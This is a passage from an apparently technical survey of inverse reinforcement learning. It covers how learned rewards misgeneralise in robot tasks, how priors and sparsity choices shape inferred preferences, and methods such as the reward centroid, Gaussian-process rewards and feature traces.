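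The feeding task is another case of one-sided data. In most trajectories the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the signed difference between spoon and mouth predicted the reward about as well as the distance did. The network relied on the signed difference, so its reward kept rising as the spoon passed the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

In the reaching task, the true reward depended only on distance to the target and effort, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. Fast movement was slightly more common in high-reward states, and the trained arm folded up and spun at speeds that never occurred in the training data. Removing the irrelevant inputs greatly improved its performance. It did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the position difference, which the reward model needs. Later sections cover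 masks that mark which inputs to ignore and features that people teach by hand.

Tien and colleagues also varied the quality of the comparisons. Their simulated users chose at random with probabilities given by the formula above, gave less weight to early events, skipped pairs of poor trajectories, or made a mistake 10% of the time. Accuracy on new pairs stayed high while the policies became much worse. One model with 99.5% validation accuracy produced a worse policy than a model with 98.5%.

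A larger network did not reliably help either. The larger of two networks learned a reward slightly closer to the true one on the training data (a distance of 0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that trained policies went on to visit (0.707 against 0.598). This distance ignores differences such as potential shaping.

Hiding a relevant feature from the reward model hurt performance the most. In a separate feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. Without that information, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The policy did not need to observe the food, since a policy that could not observe it succeeded 99.0% of the time when trained on the true reward.

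Reward learning failed on the itch task even with clean data, no irrelevant inputs and full information. A scratch counted only if the tool touched the right place, had moved far enough since the last contact and did not press too hard. The network received all the measurements needed to identify a scratch but did not learn how they interact. Its performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

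One partial exception was a simulated running robot whose true reward depended almost entirely on its forward speed. With enough comparisons, its learned reward roughly agreed with the true one.

### What carries over to demonstrations

A comparison is a choice between two trajectories, and maximum-entropy IRL treats a demonstration as a choice among all possible trajectories, using the same exponential formula. Both therefore have the same difficulties with features that vary together, one-sided data and causes the model cannot observe. These difficulties may well be worse with demonstrations, because comparisons contain more information about the reward, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) note in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. Demonstrations also come mostly from people doing the task well, whereas Tien and colleagues had trajectories of every quality.

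The spinning arm example applies less directly to most IRL methods, because they keep comparing the expert with the current agent. If the agent started to spin, the reward for spinning would fall. This protection ends when the engineer freezes the reward and uses it elsewhere, and it may also be incomplete. Tien and colleagues tried a similar correction for 50 rounds, each time collecting ten trajectories from the latest policy, adding comparisons that involved them and retraining, but the policies remained poor.

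The results on noise apply only loosely to IRL, since a demonstrator's mistakes are bad actions rather than wrong labels. The percentages in the table depend on these particular tasks and networks, so we can't use them to estimate how often IRL would fail.

### Large blue boxes and small red ones

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who prefers a large red box to a small blue one in every training comparison. A network can fit these choices perfectly using only colour, and it will then choose a small red box over a large blue one. The paper's simulation experiments test such unseen combinations by training a reward model on objects whose size and colour always vary together, then swapping the colours.

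The proposed remedy is to ask the person for the reason behind their choice, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits the network's representation of each trajectory into a part along that vector and a remainder. Training makes the first part account for the choice and discourages the remainder from doing so. This raised the accuracy of the reward under such shifts to as much as 1.5 times that of the other methods tested. The reason adds information that the boxes could not provide, so the gain doesn't show that a network can separate size from colour without it.

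A few counterexamples may not be enough to stop a reward model from learning a misleading pattern. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built small grid worlds in which such a pattern holds in 90% of training environments. In one, the agent must fetch a key, and the keys are usually yellow. In another, it must cross a row of lava to reach a goal that is usually in the same place. When the goal could appear elsewhere, the standard method scored 3.5 on average, while a method that chose its comparisons more carefully scored 7.2.

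In a third task, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and settles when it stops. An agent that walks straight to the goal and stops there will have calm water, but it could also calm the water by stopping anywhere else. Chen and colleagues ran each method five times with different random seeds. In the lava version of this task, the standard method averaged 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8. Much of this spread came from whether each run's reward favoured the goal or the calm water.

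### Rewards that fail a new agent

An engineer who watches only the agent trained alongside the reward may miss these problems. That agent began learning when the reward was different, and it may never visit the states where the final reward is wrong. McKinney and colleagues therefore recommend testing the learned reward by freezing it, training a new agent on it from scratch and measuring that agent's performance under the true reward.

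McKinney and colleagues tested rewards learned from comparisons between trajectories. In one experiment, a simulated running robot generated the trajectories while it learned. The researchers varied its total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps but kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. With more practice, the original robot ran better, but new robots trained on the frozen reward ran worse. In the longest training runs, almost all the comparisons were between good trajectories. The researchers suspect that the reward model had too few examples of bad and mediocre running to guide a robot learning from scratch.

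Their second experiment used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents rarely left it, so the data contained little information about the outer room. Single networks sometimes assigned very high rewards to places in the outer room, and some new agents went there and scored almost nothing. Averaging five networks removed the problem, and every new agent did at least as well as the original. If the five networks' errors are independent, averaging divides their standard deviation by √5, or about 2.2, so a falsely high reward in the outer room is less likely to exceed the real reward in the inner one. Averaging still adds no information about the outer room's real reward.

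The same failure occurs with demonstrations. In the point task of Szot and colleagues, the policy trained alongside guided cost learning's reward finished 0.00 from the goal, while new policies trained on that reward finished 2.07 away from the same starting places. BC-IRL had the same problem when the obstacle was present. Its original policy finished 0.08 from the goal, and new ones finished 0.62 away. Engineers should also test new policies in new situations, since those trained on f-IRL's reward succeeded from the old starting places but failed from new ones.

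### Which feature the network relies on

When two features always occur together, the network's design and training influence which one it relies on. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured this influence in trained agents, not in inferred rewards. The agents received the true reward, which was 1 point for reaching a goal object in a maze and −0.1 for every other step. Each object combined a colour with a shape, such as a red cross. 108 agents trained on either one goal or two in succession, and another 190 trained with a distracting object in the maze.

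They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, testing 276 pairs in 100 mazes each. The choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object was reached first more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties.

Salient features, which the network picks up most readily, had the most influence on what the agents pursued. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and the cross mattered most. Agents trained on a red cross later pursued crosses much more than red objects. The diamond had less influence than other shapes, and an agent trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red objects. Black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least.

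Agents also continued to pursue features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents' preference for it grew stronger, and they developed a weaker preference for the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross was much less attracted to crosses than one trained only on the red cross.

Brown and Young used one type of convolutional network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each agent. Reward models that take images as input often use convolutional networks too, so an inferred reward might also depend more on shape than colour, but Brown and Young did not test this.

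Their model of the results closely resembles the Gaussian priors of earlier sections. It gives each feature a strength (8.9 for a cross, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for a diamond), with small adjustments for pairs of features. If an agent starts with no preferences, training on a red cross assigns 67% of the object's value to the cross and 33% to red. For a red diamond, the split is 44% to the diamond and 56% to red. A Gaussian prior with the strengths as variances and the adjustments as covariances divides the credit in exactly this way when the data determine only the sum of two weights. The laptop and the papers shared the credit equally because their prior variances were equal. In this model, further training on red crosses would leave the split unchanged.

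## Priors over reward weights

When demonstrations determine only the combined effect of two features, the prior decides how to divide it between them, and more demonstrations of the same kind never overrule it. Compare the weights w with the weights w + cv, where v is an untested direction, such as raising the laptop weight while lowering the papers weight by the same amount. Both make the demonstrations equally probable, so the likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule:

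P(w + cv | demonstrations) / P(w | demonstrations) = P(w + cv) / P(w)

After a million demonstrations, the odds between the two are still the odds the engineer started with.

The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* illustrates this point with a rival to general relativity that makes all the same predictions. A physicist who only wants predictions can use either theory, but a robot's choice of reward still affects how it behaves in a new room.

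Many IRL methods have no explicit prior, but Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how to recast most earlier algorithms as a search for the most probable reward. Choosing an algorithm therefore usually means choosing a prior as well.

### Gaussian, Laplace and uniform priors

Take the laptops that always sit on a stack of papers, and suppose the demonstrations have fixed the combined effect at exactly −3. To find the most probable weights, the learner adds the logarithm of the prior to the log-likelihood. With w₁ for the laptop and w₂ for the papers, three common log-priors are, up to a constant:

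- Gaussian: −(w₁² + w₂²) / (2σ²)
- Laplace: −(|w₁| + |w₂|) / b
- Uniform: 0 if both weights lie between −c and c, and minus infinity otherwise

The Gaussian prior again gives −1.5 to each feature. The Laplace prior penalises the sum of the weights' sizes, which is 3 for every split in which neither weight is positive. It therefore ranks (−3, 0), (−1.5, −1.5) and (0, −3) equally, but penalises (−8, +5) more because those sizes add up to 13. Under the uniform prior with c = 5, every laptop weight from −5 to +2 is equally probable, so the two weights can have opposite signs. With c = 3, the range shrinks to −3 to 0 and they can't. The bound, which the engineer may have picked for convenience, therefore determines whether the learner gives any probability to the person liking to pass over papers.

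Counting papers in half-stacks changed the Gaussian split earlier, and it also affects the other two priors. The table uses σ = 1, b = 1 and c = 5, with each stack counting as 1 or 2.

| Prior | Most probable laptop weight (stack = 1) | Average laptop weight (stack = 1) | Most probable laptop weight (stack = 2) | Average laptop weight (stack = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
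| Laplace | anything from −3 to 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.79 |
| Uniform | anything from −5 to 2 | −1.5 | anything from −5 to 5 | 0 |

The most probable weights under the Laplace prior are unstable. If a stack counts as 1.01, the papers get the entire −3, because a slightly smaller weight on them produces the same effect, and if it counts as 0.99, the laptop gets all of it. The most probable weights under the Gaussian prior hardly change. In the last column, the uniform prior's average laptop weight is 0, so a robot that plans with the average would ignore a bare laptop.

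Engineers often avoid arbitrary units by dividing each feature by its spread in the data. This gives the laptop and the papers equal shares again, but it doesn't work for a feature that never occurred, because its spread is zero. An engineer who knows how some features relate can instead encode that knowledge in the prior, for example with correlated weights like those used for mirrored obstacles.

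### Sparse rewards

A sparse reward has few nonzero weights. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that Ng and Russell's original method penalises the sum of the rewards' absolute values, which encourages a sparse reward function that is nonzero in only a few states. This penalty has the same form as the log of a Laplace prior.

A Laplace prior can keep the most probable weight at exactly zero even when the demonstrations count against a feature. An example is the person who chooses n times between a plain route and one that passes a violin, and always takes the plain route. At a weight of zero, the model gives each route a probability of one half, so the log-likelihood has a slope of −n/2. A Laplace prior with scale b opposes this with a slope of 1/b, however small the weight is, so the most probable weight stays at zero until n/2 exceeds 1/b. With b = 1, it is still zero after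 two refusals, then −0.69 after three and −2.20 after ten. The slope of a Gaussian log-prior shrinks to zero as the weight approaches zero, so even one refusal moves the most probable weight.

Favouring zero weights means assuming that people care about few things. Someone carrying coffee across a table may well care only about the cup and the laptop, but a driver probably cares about more. Ng and Russell's version rests on the stronger assumption that only a few states matter. This suits a person heading for one destination, but not a person who tries to keep a comfortable distance from other cars everywhere.

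Whether a preference is sparse also depends on the feature list. Disliking obstacles on both sides takes two nonzero weights if each side has its own feature, but only one if the sides share a feature. A prior that favours sparse rewards therefore makes the same preference more plausible when the sides share a feature.

The Laplace penalty only approximates a count of nonzero weights. Penalising the count itself would rule out the even split between laptop and papers, since putting all the weight on one feature leaves fewer nonzero weights. It still wouldn't determine which feature should get the weight.

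### Searching for the fewest features

Engineers usually write the feature list by hand. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, instead search for the smallest set of features that can explain an expert whose reward changes over time. Every reward that fits a maximum-entropy expert has the form

rₜ(s, a) = log πₜ(a|s) + νₜ(s) − γE[νₜ₊₁(s′)]

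where πₜ is the expert's policy at time t and νₜ can be any function of the state, except that it must be zero at the end. The equation is linear in r and ν, so a computer can search the whole set for the reward that is simplest by some measure.

One of their measures is the number of times the reward changes, which they minimise with an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The algorithm starts at the last time step and works backwards, using binary search to find the longest final stretch that one constant reward can explain, then repeats this on the earlier steps. Making each stretch as long as possible never adds a change, because a constant reward that explains a long stretch also explains any part of it.

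Minimising the number of features is harder. Shehab and colleagues make the rewards for each time step the columns of a matrix. If every column is a weighted sum of the same K features, the matrix has rank at most K, so they look for the matrix with the lowest rank. No efficient exact method is known for minimising rank in general, so they minimise the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values. Rank is the number of nonzero singular values, so using the nuclear norm in place of rank is like using the Laplace penalty in place of a count of nonzero weights.

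They tested this relaxation on a 5-by-5 grid where an agent wanted to be at home and at a water source, with the strength of each desire drifting over 50 time steps. The method recovered both features without being told what they were. They then tested the learned rewards in two altered grids, one with blocked passages and one with cells where the agent got stuck 80% of the time. The table shows how well each resulting policy predicts the behaviour of an agent that plans with the true reward. Scores closer to zero are better.

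| What the engineer transferred | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | −1.2495 | −1.2223 |
| Reward with low nuclear norm | −1.2516 | −1.2438 |
| Reward from an earlier time-varying method | −1.3546 | −1.2778 |
| Constant maximum-entropy reward | −1.3236 | −1.3279 |
| Old policy | −1.2851 | −1.3021 |

The low-rank reward came closest to the true one in both grids. The constant reward had the true features but could not represent the drift, so its poor score is unsurprising. All the methods received the expert's exact policy for the original grid, so the demonstrations had no gaps and the test concerned changed dynamics instead.

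The method relies on drift in a person's preferences to separate the features. If the preferences never change, all the columns can be the same, and the rank is 1 however many features the person cares about. The method would also treat laptops and papers as one feature if their weights always rose and fell together.

### When sparsity removes an important feature

The driver met a horse and rider only once, and hung back. With only that one refusal as evidence, the Laplace prior with b = 1 produces a weight of exactly zero, so the trained car will overtake closely to save even a second. The slope from one refusal is −1/2 whether the driver mildly disliked passing or thought it could kill the rider. Sparsity therefore removes features according to how rarely the demonstrations tested them, regardless of the stakes.

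A similar loss occurred when Shehab and colleagues ran the exact algorithm on recorded trajectories. The true reward changed five times. The algorithm needed 8 million trajectories to find all five changes in every run, and with 200,000 it found an average of 1.1. It never found more than five, because with less data a simpler explanation fits well enough.

Much of the problem with the horse comes from keeping only the most probable weight. Under the same Laplace prior and the same single refusal, the average weight is about −0.64, so a learner that keeps the whole distribution and plans with the average would give the rider some room. Engineers can also exempt a rare feature from the penalty, but only if they anticipate that it matters.

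### Best-case, worst-case and average-case choice

An engineer may have no reason to favour one reward over another. Lazzati and Metelli sort the ways of choosing from the feasible set into three groups, which can lead to different behaviour. For example, a bare laptop might lie on the robot's shortest route. Its reward weight could be anything from −3 to 0, and a detour lowers the total reward by 1.

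A best-case method picks any reward that fits the demonstrations and treats it as correct. If that reward gives the laptop a weight of 0, the robot passes over the laptop. A worst-case method chooses the route whose largest possible loss is smallest. Passing over the laptop could lose 2, if the true weight is −3, while the detour could lose at most 1, so a robot that must commit to one route takes the detour. An average-case method weights the candidate rewards by a prior. The robot takes the detour if the average laptop weight is −1.5 and passes over the laptop if it is −0.6.

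Lazzati and Metelli consider best-case methods too optimistic and worst-case methods often too cautious. Worst-case methods also need a limit on the size of the rewards, because otherwise the possible loss is infinite whatever the robot does. Even with a limit, the calculation is generally hard. Average-case methods need a prior, but they are easier to compute because planning with the average reward minimises the average loss even in a new environment with extra constraints.

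### Why a uniform prior over rewards is not neutral

Ramachandran and Amir suggested that a learner with no information give equal probability to every reward function whose values lie between −1 and 1. With a separate value for each state and action, these functions form a many-dimensional cube. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can make some policies more probable than others before the learner sees any demonstrations.

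For example, a person in a hall can stay there or enter a study, where they can either read or play the piano from then on. With a discount factor close to 1, the time step spent entering the study hardly matters, so the best choice depends on whether staying, reading or playing has the highest reward. Under the uniform prior, each is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the learner expects an optimal person to enter the study with probability two thirds, because the study offers two of the three activities.

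A full policy also specifies what the person would do in the study if they were there, which makes four policies. The prior over the cube gives each of the two policies that enter the study a probability of 1/3 and each of the two that stay in the hall 1/6. Lazzati and Metelli want all four to have equal probability.

To achieve this, they rewrite the reward as

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] + A(s, a)

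where V(s) is the most that the expert can expect to collect from state s onwards, and A(s, a) is how far action a falls short of the best action there. A is zero for the best action and negative or zero for the others. Their prior is uniform over the rewards for which V and A stay within set limits, instead of limiting r directly. Each policy then leaves the same ranges of V and A open, and a correction to the limits allows for the way the environment stretches volumes. They construct similar priors for maximum-entropy and Bayesian experts, who give every action some probability.

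Assigning equal probability to all policies is itself a strong assumption, because it makes walking in circles as probable as fetching coffee. It also makes the prior depend on the building, so adding a third activity to the study would change the prior over the same person's preferences. Lazzati and Metelli describe their priors as a mathematical tool rather than a belief about the expert, and they show that the equality may not hold in a new environment.

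### The reward centroid

The average of the feasible rewards under such a prior is the reward centroid. Earlier Bayesian methods estimate averages by drawing many samples, but Lazzati and Metelli derive this one exactly. The limits on V are symmetric around zero, so its terms average out. For an optimal expert, A averages to the same negative number for every rejected action. After rescaling, the centroid assigns:

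- 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visits
- 0 to every other action in those states
- 1/k to every action in a state the expert never visits, where k is the number of available actions

In an unvisited state, each of the k actions gets the value 1/k. Any of them might have been the best one, so each action's value is the average of one 1 and k − 1 zeros. With five actions, each gets 0.2.

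A maximum-entropy expert's centroid is log π(a|s), and a Bayesian expert's is log(π(a|s) / max_a′ π(a′|s)). These formulas apply when the expert can reach every state. With limited recordings, the estimation procedure sets a minimum probability to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. Every action in an unrecorded state gets the logarithm of this minimum as its reward. If the minimum is 0.01, that reward is −4.6, the lowest the estimate can contain, so the robot has an incentive to avoid unrecorded states.

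All three versions give every action the same reward in a state without recordings, so if no recording includes a violin, moving towards it earns the same immediate reward as moving away. For an optimal expert, each step near the violin earns 0.8 less than repeating the expert's action in a visited state. With ten available actions the difference would be 0.9, so it depends on the number of actions available to the robot, not on the violin. The centroid also shares no features between states, so a laptop in a new place counts as unvisited even after a hundred recordings of laptops elsewhere. Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge that the method is limited to small problems with a separate entry for each state and action.

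Recovering the centroid takes more recordings when some states are rarely visited. Under the bound for an optimal expert, if the least visited of 50 states appears in 1% of recordings, about 690 recordings give a 95% chance of recovering the centroid exactly.

In their simulations, an expert on a 10-by-10 grid moved right for a few cells and then stopped. The controls were reversed in a new grid, so the action "right" moved the agent left. With a policy trained on the centroid, the agent tried to repeat the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited, much as it did with a policy built to copy how often the expert took each action in each cell. Results were similar for experts who sometimes chose at random. The simulations had no true reward to score against, so they show how the method behaves but don't test whether the expert would want that behaviour.

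If the expert moved right to reach something, repeating the action "right" is a mistake. The centroid would fail in the same way in Fu, Luo and Levine's three-state example. Lazzati and Metelli note that this weakness in the maximum-entropy version led Fu and colleagues to assume a state-only reward. Lazzati and Metelli defend the centroid by arguing that it minimises the average error when no such assumption is made. An engineer with grounds for the assumption should use it.

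### Simplicity and planning errors

All these priors assume that we know how rewards lead to behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) drops that assumption. It models a person as a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The learner sees only the policy p(R) and has to infer both R and p.

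Any reward at all then fits the behaviour, given a suitable planner. Someone who always carries coffee around the laptop might be protecting it, but other explanations fit equally well:

| Planner | Reward | What the person wants |
|---|---|---|
| Makes these movements whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for these movements, 0 for others | To make exactly these movements |
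| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for these movements, 0 for others | To avoid these movements |
| Does the opposite of what a sensible planner would do | The sensible reward with its sign reversed | To spill coffee on the laptop |

The reward in the second row is the same function as the optimal expert's centroid in visited states. Mindermann and Armstrong call such explanations degenerate, because they fit the behaviour without capturing any recognisable preference.

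Watching the person in many environments doesn't identify their reward, because the strange planners can reproduce the behaviour there too. Whatever policy the robot follows, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives that policy a loss of at least half the maximum possible.

Scientists would normally reject such explanations as contrived, but a prior that favours simplicity, which formalises that instinct, does not rule them out. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a planner and reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Any pair that explains the behaviour can be used to compute it, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour. The first three explanations in the table add only a few instructions to that program, so they are among the shortest. The fourth is about as long as the sensible explanation,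 because a program that looks for the minimum is no longer than one that looks for the maximum.

Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that the sensible explanation is longer than the degenerate ones because it has to specify every bias in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of what is rational also differ between cultures, and a person may change theirs. They present this as a conjecture, and it is the weaker part of their argument. If goals and flawed planning actually produce complicated behaviour, a detailed explanation can still be the shortest way to describe it. But the reversed reward would remain about as simple, so we still couldn't use simplicity alone to distinguish a person who wants to protect the laptop from one who wants to ruin it.

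### Modest assumptions about rationality

People infer each other's preferences all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They hope that a minimal set of these assumptions would let a learner infer the rest from data.

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, had already inferred preferences and planning errors together. In an earlier version of the argument, *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann explain that this worked because the 2015 method allowed only six planners, none of which worked against its own goals. One type of planner was rational apart from noise, one gave in to a nearby doughnut shop without expecting to, and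 one foresaw the temptation. Each type had a version that knew which restaurants were open and a version that was unsure. Some ambiguity remained, because very noisy choices look much like choices made under a reward that hardly differs between restaurants.

The human subjects in the 2015 study also took planning into account. When they saw an agent choose the doughnut shop more often, they did not simply infer that it liked doughnuts best.

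Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried weaker assumptions and let a neural network learn the planner. They assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way across similar tasks. This isn't enough by itself, since the demonstrator could still be minimising the negated reward in every task. They therefore also assumed either that the demonstrator is close to optimal or that the learner already knows the reward in some tasks. To apply the near-optimality assumption, they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrations.

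They tested this on 14-by-14 grids with 12 simulated demonstrators, including short-sighted, overconfident and easily tempted ones. The table shows the share of the maximum reward that a robot collected by planning with the inferred reward, averaged over the 12 demonstrators.

| What the learner assumed about the planner | Share of maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Unknown, but with known rewards in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks | 89.5% |
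| Starts out optimal, then adapts | 86.4% |
| Noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Optimal | 67.0% |
| Unknown, with no starting point | 2.6% |

Starting from an optimal planner raised the result from almost nothing to 86.4%, but the network without that start predicted behaviour better. With an optimal demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly after the walls moved, compared with 63.6% for the network that started as an optimal planner. It predicted well even though the reward it learned was useless, as we would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's argument.

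The learned planners were less accurate than an exact algorithm. When the demonstrator was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the maximum reward, while both learned planners stayed below 90%. But the exact planner recovered only 8.7% when the same demonstrator's actions were noisy. Shah and colleagues conclude that, until learned planners improve, engineers will need to combine flexible learning with what they know about human biases.

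All the demonstrators were simulated, and most were close to optimal, so the near-optimality assumption was usually true. It can mislead in the coffee task, where a learner that treats the distracted person's behaviour as good planning will infer that the laptop doesn't matter. Assuming that the person plans the same way each time won't correct this mistake if they are equally distracted in every recording.

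## Building structure into the reward function

Suppose the demonstrations show someone carrying full cups of coffee around a laptop, never closer than 10 centimetres. The robot may later have to carry a half-full cup, pass the laptop at 5 centimetres, or reach past a laptop with a violin beside it. An engineer must choose the form of the reward function before a prior over its weights can help, and forms that fit the demonstrations equally well can assign different rewards in each of these cases. Choosing a form therefore means choosing how to extend preferences to situations that nobody demonstrated.

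### Conjunctions of simple features

In a weighted sum, an interaction like the danger of an open cup of coffee over a laptop needs its own feature. That feature can be a conjunction, such as "open cup and near a laptop", which equals 1 when all its conditions hold and 0 otherwise. An engineer could write a few conjunctions by hand, but ten yes-or-no conditions allow about 59,000 of them (3¹⁰), because a conjunction can require each condition to be true, require it to be false or leave it out.

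In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Levine, Popović and Koltun presented an algorithm that takes a large collection of component features from the engineer and joins those relevant to the demonstrated behaviour into conjunctions. The learned reward can then transfer to any environment where the component features are defined. Levine and colleagues showed the resulting driving policies on a stretch of simulated highway not used for training. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Choi and Kim used Bayesian inference to find the useful conjunctions.

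A conjunction gives the same value to every situation that meets its conditions, so a penalty on open cups near laptops applies unchanged in a room with a violin. Conjunctions can also represent the earlier case of a person who avoids laptops only when carrying coffee, because the laptop weight can be 0 and the whole penalty can be on the conjunction.

However, several conjunctions often fit the same recordings. Suppose again that every laptop sits on a stack of papers, and that carrying an open cup over the two together has a penalty of 10.

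| Conjunction with a weight of −10 | Open cup over both (seen) | Open cup over a bare laptop (new) | Open cup over papers alone (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open cup and laptop | −10 | −10 | 0 |
| Open cup and papers | −10 | 0 | −10 |
| Open cup, laptop and papers | −10 | 0 | 0 |

A Gaussian prior on separate weights would divide the penalty between the laptop and the papers. A method that selects one conjunction relies entirely on one row, and in two of the three rows the robot carries coffee over a bare laptop. If the demonstrator never had a chance to carry an open cup near a laptop, the algorithm has no evidence for building any of the conjunctions.

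Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, point out that the 2010 method works well when states are discrete but does not suit continuous ones. It also needs an engineer to design the component features and decide, for instance, what "near a laptop" means. If the limit is 30 centimetres, the robot gets the full penalty at 29 and none at 31.

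### Rewards that vary smoothly

Similar situations usually deserve similar rewards. Levine, Popović and Koltun built this idea into the reward function in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2011), using a Gaussian process as a prior over functions. It gives the rewards for any set of situations a joint Gaussian distribution, with stronger correlations between more similar situations. An earlier section used one such correlation to link the weights for obstacles on the left and right. A Gaussian process applies the same idea to every pair of situations.

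The learner infers reward values u at a limited number of points and fills in the rest. A poster by Levine, Koltun and Popović recommends the feature values of the states visited in the demonstrations as a simple choice of points. The reward at a new point x is then

r(x) = k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ u

where k(x) lists the covariances between x and the chosen points, and K holds the covariances among the chosen points themselves.

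For example, suppose the demonstrations have fixed the reward at −1 for a distance of 10 centimetres from the laptop. The prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the rewards at two distances d centimetres apart have correlation exp(−d²/200). The last column shows a reward that rises linearly with distance, equals −1 at 10 centimetres, and stays at 0 from 30 centimetres onwards.

| Distance to laptop | Gaussian process, mean | Gaussian process, standard deviation | Linear in closeness |
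|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | −0.61 | 0.80 | −1.5 |
| 10 cm | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 20 cm | −0.61 | 0.80 | −0.5 |
| 30 cm | −0.14 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 40 cm | −0.01 | 1.00 | 0 |

The two rewards nearly agree as the robot moves away from the laptop, but as it moves closer, the Gaussian process reward rises and the linear reward falls. The Gaussian process returns to its prior mean on both sides of the known point, so a robot that follows it would choose touching the laptop over passing 10 centimetres away. The linear reward keeps falling because it has a built-in assumption that closer is worse.

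Recordings from closer in would correct the error, but a careful demonstrator doesn't provide them. Lee, Choi and Oh observe that most inverse reinforcement learning methods lack information near low-reward regions, and they also train a Gaussian-process reward on demonstrations of what not to do. Even without nearby data, the Gaussian process still gives a large standard deviation, which a cautious planner can use.

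The method also learns how relevant each feature is. A common way to do this is to let the correlation between two situations x and x′ be

exp(−½ Σⱼ λⱼ(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

where a larger λⱼ makes feature j more relevant. If no available situation contained a violin, the violin's λ multiplies zero throughout training and only a prior can determine it. With λ = 0, a violin changes nothing. With λ = 4, a violin beside the laptop multiplies the known penalty by e⁻², which shrinks it from −1 to −0.14. An unfamiliar object therefore makes the robot less careful around a familiar one. An additive reward would keep the full laptop penalty and add whatever the violin's own weight contributed.

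Even without a laptop nearby, a reward that returns to zero in unfamiliar places does not always make the robot cautious. If ordinary demonstrated steps have rewards of about −0.2, the robot can get a higher reward per step by going somewhere unfamiliar.

Similarity also depends on the features used to measure it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (2015) describes heavy reliance on handcrafted features as a bottleneck for existing methods, including those based on Gaussian processes. It proposes learning the features and the reward together from the demonstrations, but a few demonstrations may not be enough to learn both.

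### Teaching one feature at a time

In Bobu and colleagues' method, a person first teaches the robot each feature separately. The robot then uses demonstrations only to learn how to combine the features.

To teach distance from a laptop, the person holds the robot's arm directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. Bobu and colleagues call the recorded path a feature trace. The person doesn't have to put a number on any position. The method assumes that each state on the path has a higher feature value than every later state. By default, it also assumes that every path starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. A neural network learns the ordering of states using the earlier formula for comparing trajectories, with feature values in place of rewards.

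A second term in the training objective pushes all starting states towards one shared value and all final states towards another. The traces averaged 31 states, and a trace of that length gives 465 ordered pairs. Ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starting or final states whose values should match.

A trace covers positions that a good demonstration avoids. It starts right above the laptop, where the Gaussian process had no data, and this starting point marks the most extreme position.

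Once the features are ready, the robot fits one weight to each by maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Bobu and colleagues compared the result with a deep version of the same method, in which a neural network learned the whole reward from 27 coordinates of the robot's joints and nearby objects. They used three tasks on a real seven-joint arm. In the first task, the true reward depended on height above the table. The second added distance from a laptop, and the third also added distance from a person.

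For the three tasks, the deep method received up to 10, 20 and 30 demonstrations. The other method received up to 10 traces per feature and one, two or three demonstrations. Since demonstrations were about twice as long as traces, the deep method had more data in every task. In the third task, it had about 1,900 recorded states, compared with about 1,100 for the other method.

Bobu and colleagues compared each learned reward with the true reward at 10,000 positions across the arm's reach, many far from the training data. Rewards built from taught features were closer to the true reward overall. In the first task, the deep method caught up once it had enough demonstrations, and its paths were just as good. With two or three features, it learned roughly where the laptop and the person were but traded them off badly. The difference in path quality was not statistically significant across all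 three tasks. It became significant when Bobu and colleagues left out the first task, but they did this after seeing the overall result, so it is weaker evidence than the reward measurements.

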